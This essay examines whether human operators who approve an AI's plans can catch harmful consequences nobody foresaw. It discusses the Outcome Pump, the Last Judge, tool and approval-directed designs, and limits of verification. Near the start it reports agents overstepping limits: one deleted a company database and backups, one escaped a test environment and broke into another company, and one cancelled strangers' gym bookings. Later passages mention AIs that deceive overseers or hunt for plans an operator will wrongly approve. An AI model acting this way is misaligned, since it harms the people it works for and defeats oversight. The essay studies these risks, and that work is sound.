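# Whether Human Operators Can Vet an AI's Plan for Consequences They Never Anticipated

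## The problem of wishes and the idea of checking the plan first

Human approval of AI plans is a safeguard in which an AI system describes the actions it would take and the results it predicts, and a person decides whether it may go ahead. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, have proposed designs of this kind since 2004. Some ordinary software now works this way too, asking for approval before it deletes a file or sends a message. The appeal is that nobody has to write down in advance everything people care about, because a person can look at the plan and reject it. It is much less clear that this works for harms the person never thought about.

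Approving an AI's plan in advance is meant to get around a problem far older than AI. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and this included his bread and his daughter. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), point out that Midas got exactly what he asked for and could not have listed every restriction beforehand. They see the same pattern in AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps using someone's accounts and passwords. In April 2026 an agent on a routine company task ran into a problem and, while trying to solve it, deleted the company's database and all the backups. In July OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test inside an isolated environment, and the model escaped onto the internet and broke into another company to steal the answers. Another agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.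 All three completed their tasks, but the gym-goer presumably never thought to forbid cancelling reservations.

### The Outcome Pump

The best-known statement of the problem in AI safety is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the user connects it to a coin and chooses heads, it resets every future in which the coin lands tails, so the user only ever sees heads. The user can also give different outcomes different chances of a reset, so that the device favours futures that score well on some measure. It has no mind and takes no instructions in English.

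The user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building where their elderly mother is trapped. The user shows the device a photograph of her, lets its scanners pick out her body, and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her broken body into the air. This future scores very well because she is now far from the centre of the building. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it scores extremely badly, but a burning beam flattens the user before they can reach it.

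If the wisher fixes the wish by forbidding explosions, the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. If the wisher forbids falls as well, the walls may crumble until no building is left around her, or the fire may burn itself out and a rescue worker may carry out her corpse.

These repairs fail because the user objects to the death but forbids only one event that would lead to it, and the device can cause the same death in many other ways. Forbidding the death itself is not enough, since the user also cares whether the fire burns her, whether the rescue traumatises her, and whether she ever sees her family again. The user also cares what is lost in saving her. Losing the family dog would be acceptable and losing another person would not, but it is less clear whether losing a convicted murderer, two murderers, or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue would be. A list of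 prohibitions that covered all of this would have to record the user's verdict on every possible course of events. Yudkowsky compares this to programming a calculator by entering sums one at a time instead of giving it the rule for addition.

Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The judgments a person would make have a finite description, but that description need not be short. The only safe wish-granter is one that shares all the wisher's criteria, which makes the wish unnecessary. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky stressed that the claim is about how much information must go into a machine's goals, not what a clever machine could understand.

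One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the Pump only reweights things that might happen anyway, and people come out of burning buildings alive far more often than explosions hurl them out. If the user asked only that the mother be 100 metres away twenty minutes from now, she would probably be rescued. On this view, the danger comes from requests that very few futures satisfy, because the device then has to select a strange one. Others replied that the physical probabilities of events may be very different from what people expect. The commenter seems right that a short wish is less dangerous in a machine that searches less hard. This offers limited reassurance, because people want powerful AI partly for its ability to find solutions they would have missed.

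### Plans that never come to mind

Yudkowsky argues that "Get my mother out of the building" sounds safe because people do not even consider the plans they would find horrible. A neighbour who heard the request might help or walk away, but would not think of blowing up the building. The essay also describes some early biologists who predicted that selection for small populations would produce animals that held back from breeding. The biologists had considered only solutions they would have used themselves. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

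Psychologists have since found something close to this in experiments. Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, had people read stories about someone with a problem, such as a car that breaks down on the way to the airport, and judge which solutions were possible. The options included taking a taxi, levitating, selling the car in exchange for a ride, and hijacking the next car. Half the participants had 1.5 seconds to answer, and the rest had as long as they liked. Phillips reports in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, a summary for a general audience in TheScienceBreaker, that the hurried group called immoral and irrational options impossible almost 40% of the time. Participants with time to reflect rarely did. Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the effect in *The moral landscape of war*.

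This is good evidence about a reflex but weaker evidence about wishes, because the participants read about the hijacking, whereas someone making a wish has to think of such an act unaided. Research on how options come to mind is more relevant. Across nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States, Morris and colleagues found that the few options people think of are ones that have worked well in the past, even when that success has no bearing on the present case. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed the wider literature in *How we know what not to think* and reached a similar view. They concluded that by default people consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable, and exploding the building is neither.

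This habit can change with the task. In *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve*, Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger (2023) gave people a puzzle with six blocks. Bigger blocks could earn more points, but people had to rotate a block mentally to tell whether it fitted. They usually examined the promising blocks first. When the researchers changed the puzzle so that knowing about the bad blocks was more useful, people examined those first. So an operator who knows to look for bad outcomes can probably do better than someone making a casual request. But all six blocks were on the screen, so the experiment does not show that people can think of a terrible option that nobody has shown them.

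Yudkowsky's essay also gives another reason people might miss a plan, which the psychology does not address. A chimpanzee fails to think of detonating a nuclear weapon because the idea is beyond its understanding, not because it is squeamish. A machine more capable than its users could find plans that are similarly beyond them. Showing people a plan works very well when they would have been too decent to imagine it, but may do little when they cannot follow it.

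### Showing the plan before acting

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader posting as Jiro made the natural reply that the user could ask the genie how it will fulfil the wish, and let it act only once the answer is satisfactory. If the genie describes an explosion and a dead body flying out, the user tells it to try again. If it mentions the explosion but not what happens to the mother, the user asks. The user no longer has to foresee the gas main exploding, only to object when the genie describes it.

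The *operator* is the person or group who gives the AI a task and may approve or refuse its plan. A *plan* is a description of the actions the AI proposes to take and the results it predicts, which the operator receives before the AI acts. An *unanticipated consequence* is a result of a plan that the operator had not thought of when giving the task, and so had not ruled out, even if the AI predicted it. Jiro's proposal replaces *specification*, saying in advance which outcomes one wants and which one does not, with *recognition*, judging correctly that an outcome is unwanted after seeing and understanding it. Yudkowsky's essay is an argument about specification. Recognition might be much easier, and if so, the argument does not settle whether approval works.

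The proposal also requires a different machine, because the Outcome Pump has no plan to show and no language to show it in. It can undo events, so other commenters suggested having it reset every future by default unless the user types in a long password to signal that they are satisfied. The user would then judge the real outcome, and could see whether the mother was standing there. A real operator cannot undo a fire and has to judge a description instead, so the check depends on how good the description is.

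Jiro conceded that a description could be inadequate in exactly the way that makes it look adequate, leaving the user little to do about it, but thought that only an actively malicious genie would produce one. That conclusion seems hasty, because a system without malice can leave out the detail that matters if it has no idea which detail matters. Another commenter objected that people have almost no intuition for judging miraculous events, whose bad effects might be delayed or hard to see. Jiro answered that the user needs to understand the result, not every step towards it. Jiro also argued that a door left open in the rescue might fail to stop an assassin's bullet ten years later, but that people accept risks like that whenever they do anything. This answer works well for the burning building, where the bad result arrives in seconds and everybody can recognize a death. It works less well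 for an action that changes a whole society in subtle and sweeping ways, a case that a further objector raised.

Yudkowsky has also taken the approach seriously. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a *task-limited AI*, which people give bounded jobs and which stops after finishing each one. Older texts call it a "genie" or "Task AGI". An AI that pursues long-term goals on its own depends instead on *built-in values*, a description of what people want that designers place in the AI so that it chooses good plans unsupervised. Adequately describing "cure cancer" in a way that rules out killing the patients may be simpler than adequately describing everything people value. In the discussion below the entry, Yudkowsky sketches a task-limited AI that describes its plans and their probable consequences so that people can check them, then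 acts, then waits for further requests. He gives a more than 50% chance that the unsupervised kind is much harder to build.

According to Arbital, one benefit of a task-limited AI is that it can ask its user questions before and during a job, but only if an ambiguous situation arises and something identifies it as ambiguous. Cancelling a stranger's gym booking may not register as ambiguous. If the user must approve every plan, the AI doesn't need to know when to ask, but it still has to know what to mention.

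### The checking chain

An operator who sees a plan with a bad unanticipated consequence will stop it only if four things happen in turn:

1. The AI predicts the consequence. If its model of the building has no gas main, no amount of questioning will bring up the explosion.
2. The AI reports it. A plan that reads "move the mother outside by the fastest route" is accurate and useless.
3. The operator understands the report. "Rapid overpressure event at the basement service inlet" also describes the explosion.
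4. The operator refuses the plan. They have to judge the outcome unacceptable and then act on that judgment, even if they are tired or in a hurry.

This *checking chain* is a way to sort the evidence, not an established model. It separates the operator's judgment from everything that judgment depends on. When a step before the last one fails, the result is usually a *false approval*, in which the operator approves a plan with a consequence they would have refused had they understood it.

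Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the four steps succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95, each given that the steps before it succeeded. The chance of stopping the bad plan is the product:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.547

So the operator stops the plan about 55% of the time, although they recognise and refuse 95% of the bad outcomes they understand. Out of 1,000 such plans, 100 go through because the AI never predicted the consequence, 180 because it predicted the consequence but did not report it, 144 because the operator did not understand the report, and 29 because the operator understood it but approved the plan anyway. Giving the operator perfect judgment raises the success rate only to about 58%. Raising the probabilities of reporting and understanding to 0.95 each, without changing the operator's judgment, raises it to 77%.

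The probabilities are conditional because the steps are unlikely to be independent. A consequence that is hard to predict may well be hard to explain too, and a rate measured on easy cases could be badly wrong for strange ones.

Each kind of evidence about approval usually covers only one or two of these steps. Formal models of oversight mostly concern whether the relevant information reaches the operator. When experimenters plant a flaw in a plan and ask people to find it, they learn about understanding and refusal, but not about whether an AI would have predicted the flaw. Logs from deployed software can record how often people refuse, but not what they understood. Past human reviews of projects and policies also provide evidence about prediction, because people can compare the planners' forecasts with what happened.

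## Proposals to let operators approve plans, 2004 to the present

### One yes or no for the whole future

In the earliest of these designs, a person decides whether to approve a single plan for the future of the human species. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would then act wherever those extrapolated wishes agree. This is a case of built-in values, although the programmers specify a method for finding the values rather than the values themselves. Yudkowsky then asks what happens if the method runs exactly as designed and still harms people.

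One possible safeguard is a person whom Yudkowsky calls the Last Judge:

1. The AI extrapolates humanity's wishes and predicts the outcome of acting on them.
2. The judge, whom the programmers choose for tolerance and broad-mindedness, looks at the predicted outcome.
3. The judge returns one bit of information, a 1 or a 0.
4. If the answer is yes, the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion. If it is no, they stop, and humanity is no worse off than before.

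The judge cannot ask for changes. Yudkowsky writes that "steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", because he thinks programmers who adjusted the outcome to their liking would in effect be taking over the world. Repeated refusals still let the programmers steer a little. If they can reject two designs and keep the third, they have picked one future out of three, or log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries. Sixteen would give the programmers 4 bits, and he thinks anyone tempted to go that far should rethink the whole strategy.

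The judge is there to catch what the programmers failed to foresee, but Yudkowsky worries at least as much about wrong refusals as about wrong approvals. If Americans in 1800 could have seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Any good future will probably contain something that horrifies the judge too. The judge might see bereft parents, read a sophisticated moral justification for what happened to their children, and have to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky doubts that he would get ten out of ten such questions right. The essay leaves open whether the design needs a judge, and describes one as "nontrivial to set up safely". It also doesn't explain how one person could take in a prediction about an entire civilisation, so most of the steps for checking that prediction are missing.

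A later post on the forum LessWrong, *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, argues that adding a judge does not make it less urgent to decide what the AI should aim at. It says nobody can yet reliably tell a good aim from one whose results would be far worse than extinction.

### A planner that only reports

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" AI and an "agent" AI. His second objection gives Google Maps as an example of a tool, since it plans routes far better than he does but has no "utility" that it tries to maximise.

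Karnofsky had worked out the mechanics a year earlier, in emails to the programmer Jaan Tallinn. The two published them with an edited transcript of a call as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011). The user states a goal. The program returns instructions for reaching it, with a display of the intermediate and final results. The user can then add constraints or change the goal, and the program revises its instructions. An email of 18 May 2011 contains a short program for this, which in plain words runs:

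```
score = a measure of what the user wants
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) is the best so far:
        best = action
report(best)
```

The program Karnofsky describes reports the action *a* that maximises U(P(*a*, D)), where D is a fixed body of data, P predicts an outcome and U scores it. Karnofsky assumes that the program understands the user's wishes about as well as a person would. Only the prediction step has to go beyond what people and computers could already do. The program's report breaks the best action into parts and shows predictions for different times and assumptions.

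The program has no code that carries out the action. The user approves a plan by following it, as a driver follows a route. If the program misjudges what the user wants, it displays a bad suggestion, which the user can ignore. Karnofsky accepted that the argument about wishes applies to an AI that brings about outcomes, but he thought it did not apply to this design because the program only reports.

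Tallinn worried that during the prediction step, a machine working on a very hard question might seize more computing power to answer it and do damage before it had reported anything. Karnofsky replied that prediction is just a calculation, and that people predict the results of actions all the time without performing them. Tallinn also pointed out that someone could easily add a loop that repeatedly asks the program for its best action and carries it out. Competing groups would have a reason to do this, since their machines would otherwise sit idle waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed that the loop was probably easy to add, but expected people to leave it out until they were very confident it was safe.

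A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's 2012 critique described doing much the same thing at work, writing a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, giving it the power to act with as little human input as possible. This is only one person's account, but it seems more realistic than Karnofsky's expectation. Operators have an obvious reason to stop checking a program that is nearly always right, and a long run of good plans would not have prepared them for an unanticipated consequence.

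Yudkowsky also answered Karnofsky in 2012, pointing out that no real planner can try every possible action, so the plan it finds depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wants. He added that reporting the plan is a hard problem too, because a person may be unable to follow the explanation. But Yudkowsky had no exact account either of what is gained, and how much, when a human approves an AI's suggestion. He wrote that he had thought about this a good deal and had not made much progress in stating it precisely.

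Suppose that a tenth of an AI's plans are bad, and that the operator stops 55% of the bad ones, as in the invented example of the checking chain, and wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 plans, 45 bad ones and 855 good ones go ahead, so approval cuts the share of bad plans from 10% to 5%. This calculation treats the AI's plans as fixed. If the AI searches for plans that the operator will approve, the operator may no longer stop 55% of the bad ones.

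Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides advanced AIs into oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out commands; and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to act in the world. It also describes a "genie-with-a-preview," which predicts the salient features of a command's likely outcome, shows them to the user, and proceeds only if the user confirms. The user can take back a badly worded command and doesn't have to do the work by hand. But someone who follows a plan step by step can notice trouble on the way, and a user who leaves the work to the genie loses that chance, so the preview matters more. Bostrom notes that a sovereign could also have a preview, so this is not a special advantage of genies.

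### Predicting what the operator would approve

If a person has to look at every plan, the AI can only work as fast as that person reads. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way around this. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains the proposal using an operator named Hugh and an AI named Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur can handle questions in ordinary English, it could be asked what rating from 0 to 1 Hugh would give an action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

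In Christiano's proposal, Hugh usually doesn't review Arthur's decisions, because Arthur predicts his approval instead of asking for it. Hugh can therefore oversee many such agents at once. Arthur can also predict what Hugh would approve if he had assistants, powerful computers, hindsight and much more time. The predicted Hugh can judge even very small decisions. In chess, he might rate each choice about which line of play to examine next. Billions of well-judged small choices could add up to a system much smarter than Hugh.

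Christiano also wanted to avoid committing an AI to a mistake. An AI with the wrong goal may never correct it, and has a reason to hide the problem from its users. If Hugh rates actions carelessly out of apathy, Christiano expects Arthur to do lazy work, which Hugh would soon notice. Nobody has to decide in advance how Arthur should handle an unforeseen situation, because Arthur can predict how Hugh would rate an action when the situation comes up.

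In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano argues that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that its user would not approve of being killed. This argument is convincing about killing but less reassuring about a consequence the user has never considered, because the AI then has to predict an opinion the user does not yet hold.

A drawback of the design is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. If Arthur chooses chess moves this way, it plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Arthur's choices also depend on how Hugh assigns ratings. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is about to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected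 rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives across.

Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to mark down risky behaviour and to penalise a disaster much more than excessive caution. As an invented example, suppose Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for staying put and 0 for driving onto a bridge that falls. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but staying put now scores higher, so Arthur stays. An operator who merely approves the plans that work out best would never express how much worse a disaster is than excessive caution.

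When the stakes are high, Christiano proposes that the real Hugh sometimes insist that Arthur consult him even when Arthur already knows the answer, so that Arthur also asks when it is confident but wrong. Hugh may also need to understand Arthur's thinking to rate its actions well, a problem Christiano later studied separately.

### Painting every car pink

In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky later recommended that idea only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets. His writing on Arbital between 2015 and 2017 focuses on task-limited AI. The AI he describes looks for a conservative plan that changes as little as possible, then shows it to people. They check the predicted results before the AI acts, and the operator observes the actual results before asking for anything else.

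Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* defines the problem that such a system has to solve. People must give the AI examples, answers and instructions such that:

- (a) the AI can identify outcomes in which it has fulfilled the task;
- (b) the AI can generate an acceptable plan for reaching some of those outcomes, without bad side effects; and
- (c) the user can verify, through further questions, that the plan really is acceptable.

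The definition leaves out other problems, such as building the AI or getting it to accept correction. Approval appears only in (c). By that point the AI should already have a good plan and the operator is confirming it, which is much easier than being the only safeguard against a bad plan.

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* illustrates the first two parts with the deliberately silly task of painting all the cars on Earth pink and doing nothing else. Part (a) is already difficult. If someone holds a picture of a pink car up to a webcam and tells the AI to do this, the AI receives only an array of pixels. It might try to get more pink pixels in front of the camera, or to make people take pictures of cars. It might use white paint, which is cheaper and looks pink under pink light, or paint everything in the world in case some of it counts as a car.

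Part (b) rules out poisonous paint, running over people in the way, and tiny machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is painted. It also rules out bad ways to limit the plan's effect on the world, such as altering people's brains so that nobody notices the new colour.

An operator would refuse nearly all of these at a glance if the plan mentioned them. Arbital still recommends several precautions that work before the operator sees the plan. One is for the AI to generalize narrowly from examples. If 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not, the simplest rule is "all odd numbers", but a conservative rule is "odd numbers from 3 to 19". An AI that plans conservatively would make a burrito by cooking it, and could flag any unfamiliar step for the operator. If the examples fit more than one simple rule, the AI should ask the operator which one was meant. It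 should also ask the operator before it develops new technology or takes over new resources.

Arbital also suggests that the AI could avoid all big impacts or check them with the user, since "big" may be much easier to define than "bad". This precaution seems especially useful for harms that nobody thought of. Suppose that the pink paint takes a day to dry and the AI plans to paint every car in a city on the same morning. Without being told that people care about ambulances, the AI could still predict that all the traffic will stop for a day, and tell the operator. This would not help with every case, because some harmful actions have a tiny impact by most measures, as when the agent cancelled strangers' gym reservations.

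Arbital also proposes an abort button, in case the operator approves a plan and then sees that something is wrong. The button has to stop everything the AI has set going, including machines that would keep running after the AI switched itself off. A plan is "abortable" if the AI can at any moment turn it fairly quickly into a low-impact plan. Arbital lists most of these precautions as open research problems.

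In the comments on Arbital's list, Christiano says he would prefer the AI to learn most of the items on it. When people rejected a plan with huge side effects, they would stop that plan and also give the AI training data for avoiding similar ones.

In the discussion of task-limited AI on Arbital, Christiano also objected that Yudkowsky's design needed far too much human time. He pointed out that it requires a person for every medium- or long-term decision. That person may need advice from other AIs, which need people to direct them in turn, so the effort could grow exponentially. Christiano suggested modifying any design that is safe with a person checking it so that it consults the person only with a small probability. The rest of the time, it would predict the person's answer and act on that. He argued that the modified system could fail catastrophically only if a prediction was wrong or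 the original design would have failed too.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI might correctly predict a "yes" to a proposal that kills the operator, because its search had found something extreme that the operator would approve by mistake. This does not quite refute Christiano, because the real operator would have made the same mistake. But it does show the limits of his argument, since predicted approval may be almost as safe as real approval and still not be very safe. The two also disagreed about whether an AI could have low impact without a good model of what people value, which is part of a wider dispute about whether approval avoids the need for built-in values.

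### Later versions

Steven Byrnes's *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) revisits Christiano's idea without iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the training method Christiano had proposed for it, which Byrnes does not expect to work well. Byrnes takes his explanation of the idea's appeal from Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. If an AI wants a person to judge its work favourably later, deceiving that person can be a good plan. If the AI instead chooses plans by how the person would judge them now, a plan to brainwash the person scores low, because the person has not been brainwashed yet.

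Byrnes argues that an actual person cannot judge the plans. Someone going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and a useful amount of AI work would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. A person might be unable to inspect even one plan if it depends on the AI's inscrutable model of the world. So the AI needs a learned substitute for the person, and nobody knows what happens when the substitute's judgments differ from the person's. The substitute also contains no more knowledge than the person has, so it cannot evaluate a plan based on physics that the person has never heard of.

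An operator who reads only finished plans has far fewer to review, but never sees the alternatives that the AI rejected by some standard of its own.

Byrnes thinks human pride shows that something like this design can work. Someone who admires an honest friend will often avoid tricking that friend into thinking well of them, even if the trick would succeed, because they can imagine the friend's disgust at the plan. Byrnes does not claim to know how to build an AI on this basis. One commenter objected that if the imagined approval drifts from what is good, nothing corrects it.

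Seth Herd set out a proposal called "do what I mean and check" in online posts in 2024 and 2025. Under this proposal, the AI would try to work out what its operator meant by an instruction, and check its understanding with the operator before doing anything with serious consequences.

Some commercial coding agents now offer a simple version of plan approval. In the plan mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, the agent can read a project's files and draft a plan but does not edit the files until the user approves the plan.

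## Is a bad outcome easier to recognise than to rule out in advance?

The case for having operators approve an AI's plan is that a bad outcome is easier to recognise than to rule out in advance. An operator who specifies a task has to forbid every harmful way of reaching the goal before knowing which one the AI will choose. If there are a thousand and the operator forbids 990, the AI can still choose one of the other ten. An operator who reviews a plan has to judge only the route the AI has picked, and can ignore the rest unless the AI proposes them later.

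Operators also don't need to put their values into words to recognise a bad outcome, because they can judge each case as it comes up in a plan. Few people have a policy on whether software may cancel a stranger's gym booking, but most would object at once if they saw it in a plan.

So recognition clearly asks less of the operator than specification does. It could still ask more than a person can manage.

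### Teaching a robot a backflip

The classic demonstration comes from AI training rather than from plan approval. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward, so somebody normally has to write a formula for the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train behaviours that people could recognise but could not easily define or demonstrate. One was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The training had four parts, which ran side by side:

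1. Hopper moves about in a simulator, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two clips of Hopper, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call the clips equal or say that they cannot compare them.
3. A neural network learns to score Hopper's movements so that the scores predict the person's choices.
4. Hopper's control program changes to earn higher scores, which produces new clips to compare.

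If the movements in the two clips have total scores R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these chances fit the person's actual choices as closely as possible. The researchers also allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

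After the researchers made 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. On eight standard robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons, most of them made by contractors, worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Writing a reward for a backflip was difficult but possible, since *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) compares this method with a program trained on a hand-coded reward.

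The study is good evidence that people can recognise something they would struggle to define, but weaker evidence about unanticipated consequences, because nearly everything that made a backflip good or bad was visible in the clip. The standard robotics tasks include a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. The researchers removed that penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. If each flip had strained a real robot's motors, the viewers would still have chosen the best-looking flips.

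The researchers also tested a variant in which they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, using simulated judgments instead of human ones. The program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The early judgments covered only behaviour that had already appeared, so they had in effect become a specification. This favours showing the operator each new plan over having the AI rely on the operator's judgments of old ones.

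### Finding a solution and checking one

People often use an analogy from computer science to argue that a bad outcome is easier to recognise than to rule out in advance. Suppose a couple must seat 100 wedding guests at three large tables, and 300 pairs of guests refuse to share a table. There are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, ways to assign the guests to tables, and no known method quickly finds a suitable one for every possible guest list. But anyone can check a finished seating plan by making sure that none of the 300 pairs share a table.

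NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, which would mean that some solutions are quick to check but slow to find. The question, known as P versus NP, was still open in early December 2026.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked on the backflip study, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. A company can assess an employee's work in much less time than the work took.

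Leike also uses figures from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper there takes over 1,000 hours to write and four reviews take perhaps 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. Leike calls this rate incredibly high, but it seems less impressive given that NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions. Two committees that each chose a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. The agreement rate also doesn't reveal flaws that both committees missed.

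Leike accepts exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but it is very hard to tell whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

Seating plans and football matches are poor models for approval because somebody has already written the rules. The list of 300 pairs completely specifies a good seating plan, and the couple only need help finding one that meets it. Operators need approval most when nobody has such a list. The NP analogy therefore supports the claim that checking is easier than finding, but not the claim that recognising an outcome is easier than specifying it. The backflip study is better evidence for the second claim.

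John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in 2022 that the analogy is also close to circular. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it cannot show that checking is easy in general. Wentworth's counterexample was the halting problem, where producing an answer is easier than checking one. Anybody can write a program that prints "hello" and halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will halt.

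One reader replied that an operator only needs to judge the program or plan in front of them, so they don't need a method that works for every one. Christiano made the related point that someone who cannot tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. This is a good answer for approval, because an operator is free to refuse anything they cannot follow. They would reject some good plans under this policy, and they would still approve a bad plan that looked obviously fine.

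Wentworth and Christiano disagreed about how common such cases are. Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. If missing a mistake carried a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers either if mistakes in them carried the same penalty. He asked for an example of a security hole that people would struggle to recognise even after it was pointed out. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such examples even if they were common, so the lack of known examples proves little. He also pointed to juries, which often fail to tell which lawyer has the better argument. Christiano responded that he had looked at some entries to a contest for innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and that lay people could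 recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

Christiano also thought that software could help settle the matter, because anyone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. This test is hard to transfer to plans, because the equivalent would be to carry out the plan and see whether it harms anyone. Leike raises the same difficulty when he calls it an open question whether checking code is still easier than writing it if the checker is not allowed to run it. He suggests that rewriting suspicious code from scratch might be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. An operator reading a plan before it is carried out is usually in the same position as a checker who cannot run the code.

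### Flaws that people do not know to look for

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to a single belief about how easy checking is. He says careful research into his keyboard, refrigerator, water bottle or carpet would usually turn up a defect that makes his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He bought them anyway because he didn't know what to look for, which also left the manufacturers with little incentive to fix the defects.

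Wentworth's best-known example, from *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, is a portable air conditioner that Amazon customers rated 4.7 out of 5 stars. It takes in air from the room, cools some of it, and blows the rest out of the window as hot air through a single hose. Warm air from outside then leaks into the house to replace it. A buyer can feel the cool air but may never wonder where the replacement air comes from. Wentworth and Christiano have debated how bad this design is, and their disagreement is itself some evidence that some products are hard to judge.

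Wentworth gives a more troubling case in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He has often noticed his neck getting sore at a desk, and realised only after some investigation that the chair and screen were making him hold it at an awkward angle. He had adjusted to the angle without thinking, and the pain came later. Wentworth had trouble recognising the problem even while living with it, and operators who approve plans have only a description of the future to go on.

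Some commenters objected that Wentworth had changed the subject. A refrigerator may well have hidden faults, but finding them could still be far easier than building a better refrigerator. They also doubted that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy. Christiano had drawn this distinction in 2022, writing that "recognition is not trivial" is a different claim from "recognition is as hard as generation". Leike made a similar concession in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), telling the podcast host Daniel Filan that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to do, but that this "doesn't mean it's easy to evaluate".

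Wentworth replied to the commenters that a single property can cause disaster if people's survival depends on it and they cannot easily check it. Plans have many easily checked properties, and an AI can satisfy all of them without satisfying the one that matters.

Christiano and Wentworth could each be right about their own question, but approval depends more on Wentworth's. Suppose a plan takes 1,000 hours to write and 50 hours to check properly. Checking is 20 times faster than writing, but an operator with one hour will still miss a great deal. Christiano's comparison explains why delegating work can be worthwhile, since he thinks delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. That seems reasonable when the operator can return the work or undo the damage, but it is much less reassuring when the first failure destroys all the backups.

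### What an approval asserts

Refusing a plan and approving it require different kinds of evidence. To justify a refusal, the operator needs one unacceptable consequence. If C is the set of everything that would follow from the plan, then the two verdicts amount to these claims:

- **Refuse:** at least one consequence in C is unacceptable.
- **Approve:** no consequence in C is unacceptable.

A single example is enough to prove that a plan has a harmful result, which is the claim behind a refusal. Approving the plan assumes that it has no harmful results, and a list of harmless ones can't prove that, however long it is, because a harmful one may be missing. For example, an AI that plans to paint every car pink could describe fifty harmless results, and the operator could judge all fifty correctly without learning that ambulances will be off the road while the paint dries.

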